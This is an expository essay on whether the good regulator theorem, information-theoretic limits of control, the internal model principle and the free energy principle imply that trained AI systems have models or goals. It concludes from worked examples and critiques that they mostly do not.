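# Do Theorems about Regulators and Free Energy Show That Trained Systems Have Goals?

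## The argument from good performance to goals

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is a system whose actions keep some outcome within bounds, or make it less uncertain, despite disturbances. The usual example is a thermostat, which holds a room at a steady temperature while the weather changes. In the 1970s, control theorists proved related results, versions of what they call the internal model principle. Later work set limits on how well a controller can do with a given amount of information. In the 2020s, researchers proved theorems about when a capable AI agent must have learned to predict its environment. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts instead from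 the fact that some things keep themselves in existence, and reaches a similar-sounding conclusion.

These results attract people who think about AI because it is hard to know what goes on inside a modern AI system. Most such systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic process adjusts the parameters until the network scores well on some measure. The builders can see the score, but they cannot easily tell what the network learned in order to achieve it. A theorem that let them use the score to infer what the network learned would be very useful, and some writers think one already exists. A few go further and infer that trained systems have something like goals.

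### Two versions of the argument

The version that starts from regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained system performs well at its task.
2. Whatever performs well is, or contains, a model of the thing it acts on.
3. A system that uses a model to bring about outcomes has goals.
4. So a trained system has goals.

The theorems are supposed to establish premise 2. Premise 1 is an observation, and premise 3 is a philosophical claim about what it takes to have a goal. Because a system can contain a model without using it, the argument needs a further assumption to connect premises 2 and 3, namely that the system uses its model to choose what to do. The word "model" must also mean the same thing throughout. If premise 2 is true only in a weak sense of the word and premise 3 is plausible only in a strong sense, the conclusion does not follow.

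The free energy version never mentions a task or a score:

1. Whatever persists behind a boundary that separates it from its surroundings minimises free energy.
2. To minimise free energy is to infer what is going on outside and to act on preferences about it.
3. A trained system persists behind such a boundary.
4. So a trained system has beliefs and preferences.

Free energy is short for variational free energy, a quantity computed from a model, a belief and an observation. It is never less than the observation's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that observation. If premise 1 applies as widely as its wording suggests, the argument covers many things besides AI. Premise 2 introduces the psychological vocabulary, and much depends on what "is" means there. It might mean that the system really infers and prefers, or only that someone can describe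 it that way.

### Who draws the inference

The step from performance to models is common in the sciences of the mind. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists researchers who cite the theorems as proof of it or as strong evidence for it. In 2013 the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors used the good regulator theorem to argue that a brain which regulates its dealings with the environment well "must build and use a model of that environment". By a model they meant a representation that a person uses to form expectations and simulate possible futures. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, cited the same theorem in 2021 for a less demanding notion, on which a model's dynamics mirror those of its target. In robotics, Christopher Atkeson's 2020 paper of advice to new graduate students cites both the good regulator theorem and the internal model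 principle as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model. Thobani also names Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, Anil Seth's work on the brain as a predictive regulator, and a paper on theories of consciousness by Michael Graziano and colleagues.

By this account, all of these people cite the theorems to support claims about models, and nothing in the list concerns the goals of AI systems. The citations give premise 2 the standing of established mathematics. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper had over 1,700 citations. A commenter on that post worries that much of the later work may rest on the paper's title, without anyone having checked whether the proof supports it.

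Some discussions of AI safety take the further step towards goals. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, complained that Conant and Ashby's title and summary were perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper, and then offered his own theorem about when a regulator with limited memory has to store a model. One reader of the post, who admitted to lacking the mathematics to evaluate it, put nearly the whole regulator argument in one sentence, concluding that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended, real-world tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments" for something resembling expected utility maximisation. Maximising expected utility means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The reader was amazed that such conclusions might be provable, at least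 under plausible conditions, when they had looked like conjectures that the behaviour of networks had so far happened to support. The reader then played down the provability and invited pushback, so the comment is better read as a first reaction than as a settled position.

In another online discussion, under the post *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a commenter had seen no argument that a generally intelligent agent could reshape the world without being the kind of system that predictions of AI catastrophe describe, and suspected that mathematics might one day rule this out. The comment does not mention regulators. The same discussion contains the useful objection that calling a powerful agent "approximately well-described" as an expected utility maximiser is different from claiming that it has an explicit utility function from the moment it is switched on.

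### The concepts behind the premises

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines a system's actions from its inputs or memory. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it as it was in between. The last part needs a little memory. If a coin toss decided the setting in the middle range instead, the policy would be partly random.

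Engineers usually adjust a network's parameters by gradient descent. For example, a network with a single parameter *w* might make predictions by multiplying its input by *w*. If the right answer for the input 2 is 6, then at *w* = 1 the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient, or slope of the error with respect to *w*, is −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. If the size of each step is 0.05 times the slope, *w* goes to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. In a real network, gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once, using a very large number of examples.

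Often nobody can supply the correct answer, but the system's actions can still be scored. Training by reward (reinforcement learning) then makes the actions that scored well more probable. For example, a system might have two buttons, of which only the right-hand one earns a reward, of 1. It presses that button with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the parameter θ starts at 0, so at first it presses each button half the time. After each press of the right-hand button, a standard rule raises θ by the reward times the probability of pressing the other button. The first such press raises θ by 0.5, which increases the probability of pressing the right-hand button from 0.5 to about 0.62. Pressing the left-hand button earns no reward and leaves θ unchanged, and after enough rounds the system rarely presses it. The error in the first example and the reward in this one are training objectives, the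 measures that the training process uses to adjust the system. It is a separate question whether the trained network contains anything that represents its training objective.

A policy is optimal when no other available policy does better on the chosen measure. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the optimal policy for guessing its tosses is to guess heads every time, which is right in 70% of cases. Matching the coin's frequencies by randomly guessing heads 70% of the time is right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training does not guarantee optimality, because gradient descent improves a policy in small steps from its starting point and can stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best available.

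Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity, in bits. For a quantity whose values *z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

If a room is equally likely to be at any of four temperatures, the entropy is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which. If a thermostat always brings the room to 20 degrees, the entropy is zero. Entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C) from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem. The entropy of that outcome is as low as possible, even though nobody could live in the room.

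Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the outdoor temperature has four equally likely values and a crude sensor reports only whether it is in the colder or warmer half, the report reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the sensor and the temperature share 1 bit. A broken sensor that always reads "warm" shares 0 bits with the temperature.

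### When a definition lets in too much

A triviality objection is the charge that a definition is so permissive that it covers cases where the concept plainly does not apply. For example, if a clock is defined as anything whose state changes with time, a rusting gate is a clock. Objections of this kind are old in the philosophy of computing. David Chalmers asked in the title of a 1996 paper whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton (a simple abstract computer), because it seems to under a loose enough definition of "implements".

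Thobani distinguishes three responses. One can fix the definition, for instance by requiring that a clock change at a steady rate that someone can read. One can drop the concept because it is no longer useful. Or one can accept that the gate is a clock.

Accepting the consequence saves premise 2 of the regulator version, but if very simple devices then have models, premise 3 looks much less plausible, since it threatens to give them goals too. Dropping the concept of a model leaves no argument about goals. Thobani, who raises the objection against both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, prefers to repair the concept by requiring a genuine model to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. A proof about models in the weak sense does not carry over to this stronger sense, so Thobani calls for a new theorem. Thobani also raises the worry about part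 of the free energy literature. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston argued in 2020 that a controller's model of its environment consists in its own dynamics, including its actions over time. Thobani thinks that anyone who uses the word so broadly should worry about counting too many things as models.

In the debate about AI, Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* makes the same objection to another theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah argues that such theorems do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over outcomes, so it cannot prove that an agent must have them. One review on the Alignment Forum page *Reviews (All Years)* also explains that any policy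 maximises some utility function. A machine that only presses the left-hand button, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to a history of nothing but left-hand presses and 0 to every other history. A second reviewer accepts Shah's main argument but finds the title too strong, because an agent that nobody can talk into endlessly handing over money for nothing is somewhat goal-directed. Shah made an exception for agents that maximise an *explicitly represented* utility function. He expected them to usually behave in a goal-driven way, since a function has to be fairly simple for a system to represent it.

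### Four questions for every result

The results differ a good deal in their assumptions and in their vocabulary, and the same four questions help to compare them.

1. What performance does the result assume? It could be perfect success, the best possible score, a score close to the best, or mere survival. Trained systems make mistakes, so a theorem about flawless performers may not apply to them.

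2. What counts as a model? Seligman and his co-authors meant a simulator of possible futures and Piantadosi meant a matching structure, yet both cited the same proof.

3. Does the result describe the system's inside, or only its input and output? One calculator may multiply by looking up the answer in a stored table and another by carrying digits. They give identical answers, and a theorem that concerns only the answers cannot tell them apart. Wentworth presses the same distinction when he separates a regulator that reconstructs the state of the world from one that merely behaves as though it did.

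4. Where does the goal enter? It might be something that the theorem's user writes in at the start, by choosing which outcomes count as good, or it might be something that the proof discovers in the system. Only in the second case would the mathematics be evidence that the system has a goal.

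## Regulation: what keeping an outcome steady requires

Suppose a disturbance S is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A regulator responds with an action R, which is also 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome Z is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If R is always 1, then Z is 1, 2 or 0 depending on S, each with probability one third. Its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, the maximum for three possible values. If the regulator instead follows the rule R = −S modulo 3, responding to 0 with 0, to 1 with 2 and to 2 with 1, then Z is always 0 and its entropy is zero.

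Only the second regulator's action depends on the disturbance. The good regulator theorem is a general statement about this dependence, and a later theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd quantifies it.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) starts from an account of regulation that includes a goal. Its example is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light are disturbances, S describes the bird and the gun, and R describes what happens in the hunter's brain. The outcomes that are hits form a set G of good outcomes. The hunter is a good regulator if the outcome falls in G whatever the disturbance.

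They then considered other measures of success and chose low entropy of the outcome for the proof. Entropy has the advantage of working even when people can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species in a trawler's catch. But from that point on, the mathematics doesn't use the set G. If the only outcomes are a hit and a miss, a hunter who always misses has an outcome entropy of zero, so by this measure he regulates as well as one who always hits.

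The theorem has three ingredients:

- The state S takes each of its possible values *s* with a fixed probability *p*(*s*).
- The regulator is a policy *p*(*r* | *s*), which gives the probability of each action *r* in each state *s*.
- The outcome is Z = ψ(*r*, *s*), where ψ is a fixed function with no randomness of its own.

A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator obeys R = h(S) for some function h, so the system's state determines the regulator's action. In the proof, the regulator is a "model" of the system only in this sense.

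The main step in the proof is a lemma stating that, under an optimal regulator, the state alone determines the outcome. For example, suppose a regulator follows R = −S when S is 1 or 2, but flips a fair coin to choose between R = 0 and R = 1 when S is 0. Then Z is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.650 bits. Loading the coin so that R = 1 comes up only a quarter of the time lowers the entropy to 0.414 bits, and never using R = 1 in that state lowers it to zero.

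The general argument works in the same way. Suppose that in some state a policy takes the actions *r*₁ and *r*₂, each with positive probability, and that they lead to different outcomes *z*₁ and *z*₂. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the overall probabilities of those outcomes, labelled so that *p*₁ is at least as large as *p*₂. Now shift a small amount of probability δ from *r*₂ to *r*₁ in that state. The probability of *z*₁ rises to *p*₁ + δ, the probability of *z*₂ falls to *p*₂ − δ, and nothing else changes. The slope of the entropy with respect to δ is

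log₂[(p₂ − δ) / (p₁ + δ)],

which is negative for any δ above zero, because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. So the shift lowers the entropy, and the original policy was not optimal.

An optimal regulator can still randomise between actions that have the same outcome. For example, a fourth action, R = 3, would have the same effect as R = 0 because 3 leaves no remainder on division by 3. When S is 0, the regulator could choose between R = 0 and R = 3 by coin flip without affecting Z, so the state does not determine its action. Conant and Ashby call this kind of randomness unnecessary complexity. We can remove it by keeping only one of the equivalent actions in each state. H(Z) stays the same, and each state now has exactly one action. This assignment of actions to states is the function h.

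To shorten the proof, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The modulo-3 example violates this assumption, because the rules R = −S, R = 1 − S and R = 2 − S hold Z at 0, 1 and 2 respectively, each with zero entropy. The proof still holds, since the argument above applies to each optimal regulator separately. But the example matters for the question of goals because every rule of the form R = c − S is optimal, so an observer who knows only that a regulator is optimal cannot tell which outcome c it maintains.

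Scholten's thermostat makes the same point with an undesirable value of c, 350°F. The usual defence is that low entropy is only part of what a regulator needs. In a footnote, Thobani credits a reviewer with suggesting that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that where the range lies was a matter of choice. That is a reasonable way to study regulators, but it means that the assigned target, the set of outcomes that someone counts as good, comes from outside the theorem.

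### "Every" and "model"

Readers have had trouble working out what the theorem is. A comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematical physicist John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He offered his own guess at its essential core. Harwood found no explanation in control theory textbooks and wrote *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* partly to fill the gap. One commenter there was surprised that this was really the theorem, since it seemed too obvious to be interesting and had nothing to do with modelling, and Harwood agreed.

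The title of Conant and Ashby's paper makes a claim about every good regulator, but the proof establishes a weaker result. In their comments on the proof, they acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but said that all of these are unnecessarily complex. According to Thobani, the proof shows that if a system has a good regulator, then some good regulator is a function of S.

How much this weakens the theorem depends on whether anything favours regulators that are simple in this sense. Thobani points out that a noiseless device may take more work to design than a slightly noisy one. Training does not obviously favour simple regulators either. In the example with four actions, a training process that scored only Z would give R = 0 and R = 3 the same score when S is 0, so the score would not push the regulator towards using just one of them.

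Optimality is an even stricter condition. A regulator that follows R = −S but lets Z slip to 1 at random once in a thousand rounds has an outcome entropy of only about 0.011 bits, yet the theorem does not apply to it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life research has produced many successful systems without an evident model, and then offer a different theorem.

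The word "model" causes more trouble than "every". Conant and Ashby considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, relief maps with exaggerated mountains, and subway maps that are accurate only in their connections, and they found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any assertion true, including their own title. The definition they chose requires only a function from states to actions.

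Thobani's counterexample is a golf putt. S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter (60 to 120 degrees), and Z is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. Every regulator is then optimal, and the simplest ones use a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant counts as a function of S, so by the theorem's standard the putter is a model of the hole's position, even though its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

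Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which suggests a one-to-one match, but the theorem does not require one. The match is one-to-one in the modulo-3 example, because anyone who knows c and observes R can work out S. It is therefore somewhat informative to call that regulator a model of S. But the match comes from the arithmetic of S + R, which leaves no other way to hold Z steady, and the theorem would still hold if the arithmetic were different.

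Even when the match is one-to-one, it is doubtful that the regulator is a model, because the proof describes it by *p*(*r* | *s*), which gives it direct and perfect access to the state. If the outcome were S − R, a wire that passed S through would be a perfect regulator. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that something that merely copies its input does not sound like a model. People usually make models to reconstruct something they cannot observe directly, which the regulator in this proof does not need to do.

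Later papers often omit these limits. A comparison table in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) correctly restricts the theorem to the simplest of the regulators that minimise H(Z), but then summarises the theorem's use as showing that model-building is required.

### What a thermostat senses

The thermostat, the device people most often use to illustrate the theorem, does not fit it. In Harwood's explanation, the thermostat measures S, the random variation in outdoor temperature, and turns on the heating or air conditioning accordingly. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, Z. S therefore has no direct influence on R. Kennaway thinks the same is true of every control system, since he would hardly call something control if it did not sense the variable it controls.

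The objection is right about thermostats. If a thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, the heating is sometimes on and sometimes off even when it is steadily 5 degrees outside. The outdoor temperature therefore does not determine what the thermostat does, so by the theorem's definition the thermostat is not a model of the weather. This is not a counterexample, because the theorem does not cover ordinary thermostats like this one, which lets the room drift between 19 and 21 degrees when a better regulator could hold it steadier.

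Conant and Ashby had considered devices of this kind, which they called error-controlled. Information about the disturbance reaches such a regulator only through the system. They argued that error control can never bring H(Z) to zero, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. They contrasted it with control by the cause of the error, using a cow as their example. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if a stream of ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby called error control primitive and inferior, and wrote the rest of their paper with the other kind in mind, though they thought much of it applied to both.

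Other commenters tried to include the thermostat by dividing time into steps, so that the outcome at one step becomes an input to the action at the next. In the modulo-3 example, a regulator that senses only the previous outcome can succeed if S keeps the same value from round to round. It can start with R = 0, which makes the first outcome equal to S, then switch to R = c minus that outcome and stay there, so that Z equals c from the second round on. But if S takes a fresh random value in every round, the previous outcome carries no information about the present disturbance, and no rule can reduce the outcome's entropy below 1.585 bits. Feedback of this kind therefore needs a disturbance with some persistence or pattern, which is the case the internal model principle covers.

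Kennaway rejected the division into steps. He replied that a thermostat operates in continuous time, so the resulting diagram has an indefinite number of parts, and nobody can reason about it except by treating it as the loop it was supposed to replace. He also pointed to industrial controllers that hold a temperature very precisely. They sense only that temperature, and they set the heating from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. He found no sign of a model in the manual for one of them.

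A defender answered that the theorem concerns optimal control, so it hardly matters that everyday devices manage with simple methods. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer a model from good performance, because it concedes that a system can perform very well without one. Others offered examples of systems that do not sense their outcome, such as a dishwasher that runs a fixed programme, or a robot that estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned. Kennaway replied that the robot controls its estimate, and that its real position drifts.

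Papers on the theorem still use the thermostat as an example. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) opens with one, then proposes Daisyworld as a candidate world model. Daisyworld is James Lovelock's imaginary planet, where the growth of daisies keeps the temperature steady. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", but argues that the theorem does not support claims of machine consciousness. The argument about consciousness is sound, but the claim about the thermostat misreads the theorem, because room temperature is the outcome Z, and the function in the proof runs from S to R.

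### When the regulator sees only part of the state

The assumption of perfect access to the state is easier to relax, as Harwood did in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025). In this version, the regulator receives an observation X, which may be noisy or incomplete, and the outcome may depend on chance as well as on S and R. A good regulator again achieves the lowest possible H(Z) without needless randomness. Harwood proved that its action depends only on the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation, so it responds in the same way to any two observations that give the same probabilities.

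Suppose, for instance, that the regulator in the modulo-3 example senses only a lamp. The lamp is white when S is 0. When S is 1 or 2, the lamp is red or green at random, independently of which value S has. Red and green therefore give the same posterior, with S equally likely to be 1 or 2. The regulator does best if it responds to white with R = 0 and to both colours with the same action, say R = 2. Z is then 0 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. If the regulator instead responds to red with R = 2 and to green with R = 1, the entropy rises to 1.252 bits.

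Wentworth had already proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility, but he was not sure that it held for entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility by choosing the best action for each observation separately, but entropy depends on how the actions for different observations combine. With a constant R in the modulo-3 example, each value of S determines Z, yet the overall entropy of Z is at its maximum because the three resulting values differ. Harwood's proof therefore changes the policy for one observation while holding the rest fixed. The entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, and strictly greater if the distributions differ. So randomising between two actions that lead to different distributions of Z always gives higher entropy than consistently using the better of the two.

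The result comes closer to the ordinary idea of a model, since a posterior is roughly what a well-informed person would believe about the state. But Harwood says explicitly that it concerns behaviour, not structure. A good regulator gives the same outputs for the same inputs as one that calculates the posterior and acts on it. A card that reads "white 0, red 2, green 2" meets this condition without calculating anything, and in some settings the good regulator still gives the same output whatever the input. Wentworth's stronger theorem, for regulators with limited memory, does concern internal structure.

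### The price of lower entropy

Neither version of the theorem gives the amount of information a regulator needs about the state. Both the golf putter, which needs none, and the modulo-3 regulator, which needs all of it, satisfy the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd supplied a measure in 2000, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and gave a fuller treatment in 2004, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

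They consider a system in a random state X. A controller takes an action A, and the system moves to a new state Y, possibly with some randomness. The result is

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X; A).

The left-hand side, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), is the number of bits by which the entropy fell. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. A blind policy is one whose action is independent of the state, such as always doing the same thing or tossing a coin. ΔH(max blind) is the largest reduction any blind policy can achieve in this system, over all starting distributions. A controller can therefore exceed that baseline by k bits only if its action carries at least k bits of information about the starting state.

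The baseline is needed because some surroundings become more orderly without any sensing. Earplugs reduce the noise that reaches someone's ears, but their "action" is the same whatever the sound, so it carries no information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and play an inverted copy, which requires a great deal of information about it. The inequality applies to how much quieter the headphones make things than the best fixed arrangement could.

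The proof takes three steps. First, pick one action *a* and consider only the occasions on which the controller takes it. On those occasions the controller behaves exactly like a blind policy that always takes *a*, working on a system whose states have the distribution *p*(*x* | *a*). So the entropy cannot fall by more than the baseline:

H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ ΔH(max blind).

Second, averaging over all the actions gives H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH(max blind). Third, knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the new state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A). Putting these together,

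ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X | A) + ΔH(max blind),

and H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information.

In the modulo-3 example, X is S, A is R and Y is Z. A fixed R only relabels the states, which leaves the entropy unchanged, and choosing R at random without regard to S cannot lower it, so the baseline is zero. The rule R = c − S lowers the entropy from 1.585 bits to zero, and R shares 1.585 bits of information with S, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. With the white, red and green lamp, the best regulator lowers the entropy by 0.667 bits using 0.918 bits of information, so the inequality is strict.

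The first step of the proof also shows why the baseline has to cover every starting distribution. A controller that senses the state splits the original distribution into several narrower ones, and a blind policy may do much better on one of those than on the original. For example, suppose a lock has 32 possible codes. The right code always produces the same result, and a wrong one produces any of 31 other results at random. If the code is equally likely to be either of two known ones, the starting entropy is 1 bit. A blind guess is wrong half the time and raises the entropy by 2.48 bits, to about 3.48 bits. Someone who has learned which of the two codes is right reduces the entropy to zero, a reduction of 1 bit for 1 bit of information. This is 3.48 bits better than the blind guess on the same distribution, so using that guess as the baseline would violate the inequality. The best blind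 policy from any starting distribution achieves a reduction of zero, so the gain over that baseline is 1 bit and the inequality holds.

A guessing game shows how much each further bit of information can reduce the entropy of an outcome. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, so the string has 5 bits of entropy. A player then enters a string. If it matches, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player with no information does best by entering a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111, which leaves 4.938 bits. A player who can see the first digit copies it and fills in the rest with ones, which leaves 4.851 bits. Seeing two digits leaves 4.637 bits, seeing four leaves about 2.83, and seeing all five leaves 0.

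Seeing the early digits removes very little entropy in this game. The baseline is 1 bit, because a blind player who always enters 11111 removes 1 bit when the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. Players who see one or two digits remove less than that, so an observer who knows only the entropies cannot tell that they saw anything. The player who sees four digits removes about 2.17 bits, so the observer can infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, though the true figure is 4. The estimate improves if the computer draws only strings that end in 1. The same player then always matches the string, the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, and the observer can infer at least 3 bits.

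The baseline can also hide information completely. If the modulo-3 regulator has an extra action that sets Z to 2 whatever the state, a blind policy can remove all 1.585 bits by always using that action. A regulator that holds Z at 0 with the rule R = −S still shares 1.585 bits with the state, but the inequality no longer requires it to share any. If the target is 0, the extra action is useless, and no blind policy can hit the target reliably. The entropy of Z doesn't reflect this difference, because it is zero whether Z is always 2 or always 0. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged this sort of limit in their first paper, where they wrote that control requires limiting a system's entropy but also requires more.

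### Information without a model

A system's state must share information with the current state of the world for the system to model that state more accurately than was already predictable. General knowledge of how the world works doesn't require this, since someone can know that Z = S + R modulo 3 without knowing today's S. Although information about the current state is necessary for modeling it, a system can have all of that information without having anything worth calling a model.

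Under the rule R = S in the modulo-3 example, R shares the full 1.585 bits with S. The outcome is then 2S modulo 3, which is 0, 2 or 1 with equal probability, so the entropy of Z is also 1.585 bits and the regulator has not made the outcome any steadier. Similarly, a player in the guessing game who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information and no matches. Mutual information measures how well one quantity tracks another, whereas a world model predicts how the state will change under each available action. Neither of these policies contains such a prediction.

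I(X; A) does not measure whether a controller uses its information well or badly. Touchette and Lloyd analysed a controller that reads a noisy sensor and moves the system back by the amount of the reading. When the state's variance is three times the noise's variance, by their formulas the reading carries 1 bit of information about the state, but this controller removes only about 0.79 bits of entropy because it reacts to the noise as well as to the state. If it moves the system back by three quarters of the reading instead, it removes the full bit. I(X; A) is the same for both controllers, even though the second is better adjusted to the reliability of its sensor.

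### The four questions

The results differ most in the performance they assume. Conant and Ashby's result requires a regulator that is exactly optimal and has no unnecessary randomness, and so does Harwood's. Trained systems rarely meet that standard, and usually nobody can check whether they do. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality holds for any controller, so it could in principle apply to a trained system that makes mistakes. To use it, someone would have to calculate the blind baseline, and the system would have to beat it.

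In the 1970 proof, a model is a fixed rule for choosing an action from the state, and the rule may give the same action in every state. Harwood's version replaces the state with the posterior. Touchette and Lloyd do not claim to have found models, and their inequality gives only a minimum number of shared bits. None of these results supports the second premise of the regulator argument in the sense Seligman and his co-authors intended.

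All three results concern inputs, actions and outcomes, so they give no reason to expect a neural network to calculate its actions rather than look them up in a table.

The person applying the theorem chooses which variable to call Z, and the only standard of success is low entropy in Z. An observer can find out what a regulator maintains by watching Z settle. But regulators that hold Z at 0, at 1 and at 2 all satisfy every condition in these theorems, and so does one that reliably produces an outcome nobody wants.

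## Internal model: reproducing the dynamics of a disturbance

The internal model principle is a family of theorems about what a regulator must contain to cancel a disturbance that follows a pattern while sensing only the outcome. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in the 1970s for linear systems, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes. If a controller cancels every disturbance of some class exactly, even when the equipment's properties change slightly, then it must sense the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

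### An integrator and an oscillator

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one. It changes at the rate x' = u + d, where u is the controller's action and d is a constant disturbance of 2. If the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with u = −4x, then x settles at 0.5, where −4x + 2 = 0. The error persists because the controller does nothing when x is zero, so the disturbance would push x up again. A stronger reaction, u = −40x, only reduces the error to 0.05.

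Adding a fixed offset, so that u = −4x − 2, removes the error for this disturbance only. If d rises to 3, an error of 0.25 returns.

An integrator works for any constant d. It is a memory w that accumulates the error, here according to w' = −3x, and the action becomes u = −4x + w. Starting from x = 0.5 and w = 0, x is about 0.26 and w is about −1.19 after one unit of time. After five units, x is about 0.005 and w is about −1.98. As x approaches 0, w approaches −2, so the integrator eventually stores the disturbance with its sign reversed. If d changes to 3, w moves to −3 without any retuning of the controller. If the heater is 50% stronger than the designer thought, w settles at −1.33 instead of −2, and x still goes to zero.

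This is the accumulated-error term in the industrial controllers that Kennaway described. He found no sign of a model in their manual, but by the standard of the internal model principle, the accumulated error is the model. A constant disturbance d obeys d' = 0, and the accumulated error w obeys the same equation, w' = 0, when the error is zero.

To cancel an oscillating disturbance exactly, the controller has to reproduce different dynamics. For example, d = 2 sin t obeys d'' = −d. The integrator only reduces the amplitude of the error from about 0.49 to 0.45. The controller needs two memory variables that oscillate by themselves at the right frequency, for instance p' = q − 3x and q' = −p, with u = −4x + p. Once x reaches zero, p and q keep oscillating and p equals −2 sin t. The early errors set the amplitude and timing of this oscillation, but its frequency has to be in the controller's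 equations unless another mechanism adjusts those equations.

An internal model that is slightly wrong still helps the controller. If the disturbance oscillates 10% faster than the controller's own oscillator, the remaining error swings by about 0.13. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) describe a similar result for controllers that adapt their internal model. When the model leaves out part of the disturbance, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as the model improves.

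### Wonham's general version

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, replaced the differential equations with plain sets and functions so that the result would also cover nonlinear systems. The, setup has three components: the plant, or the thing to be regulated; the controller; and the exosystem, the outside process that generates the disturbances or the signals for the plant to follow. Someone also specifies a set K of good states. Thobani lists four assumptions, and the integrator meets all of them once it has settled.

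1. **Internal stability.** The state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant. When d is 2, w is −2 and x is 0.
2. **Exosystem detectability.** While regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states would reveal the exosystem's initial state. Anyone who reads w = −2 can work out that d = 2.
3. **Perfect regulation.** The system stays in K, at least in the limit. Here x goes to zero.
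4. **Error feedback.** While the system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. When x is zero, w stays where it is.

The theorem concludes that the controller has an internal model, meaning that during perfect regulation it runs autonomously, without input, and that each exosystem state maps to a different controller state. When the exosystem changes state, the controller therefore changes to the corresponding state.

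The core of the proof shows that different exosystem states go with different controller states. If two different exosystem states went with the same controller state, then by the error feedback assumption every later controller state would also be the same in both cases. It would then be impossible to determine the exosystem's starting state from the sequence of controller states, which contradicts detectability.

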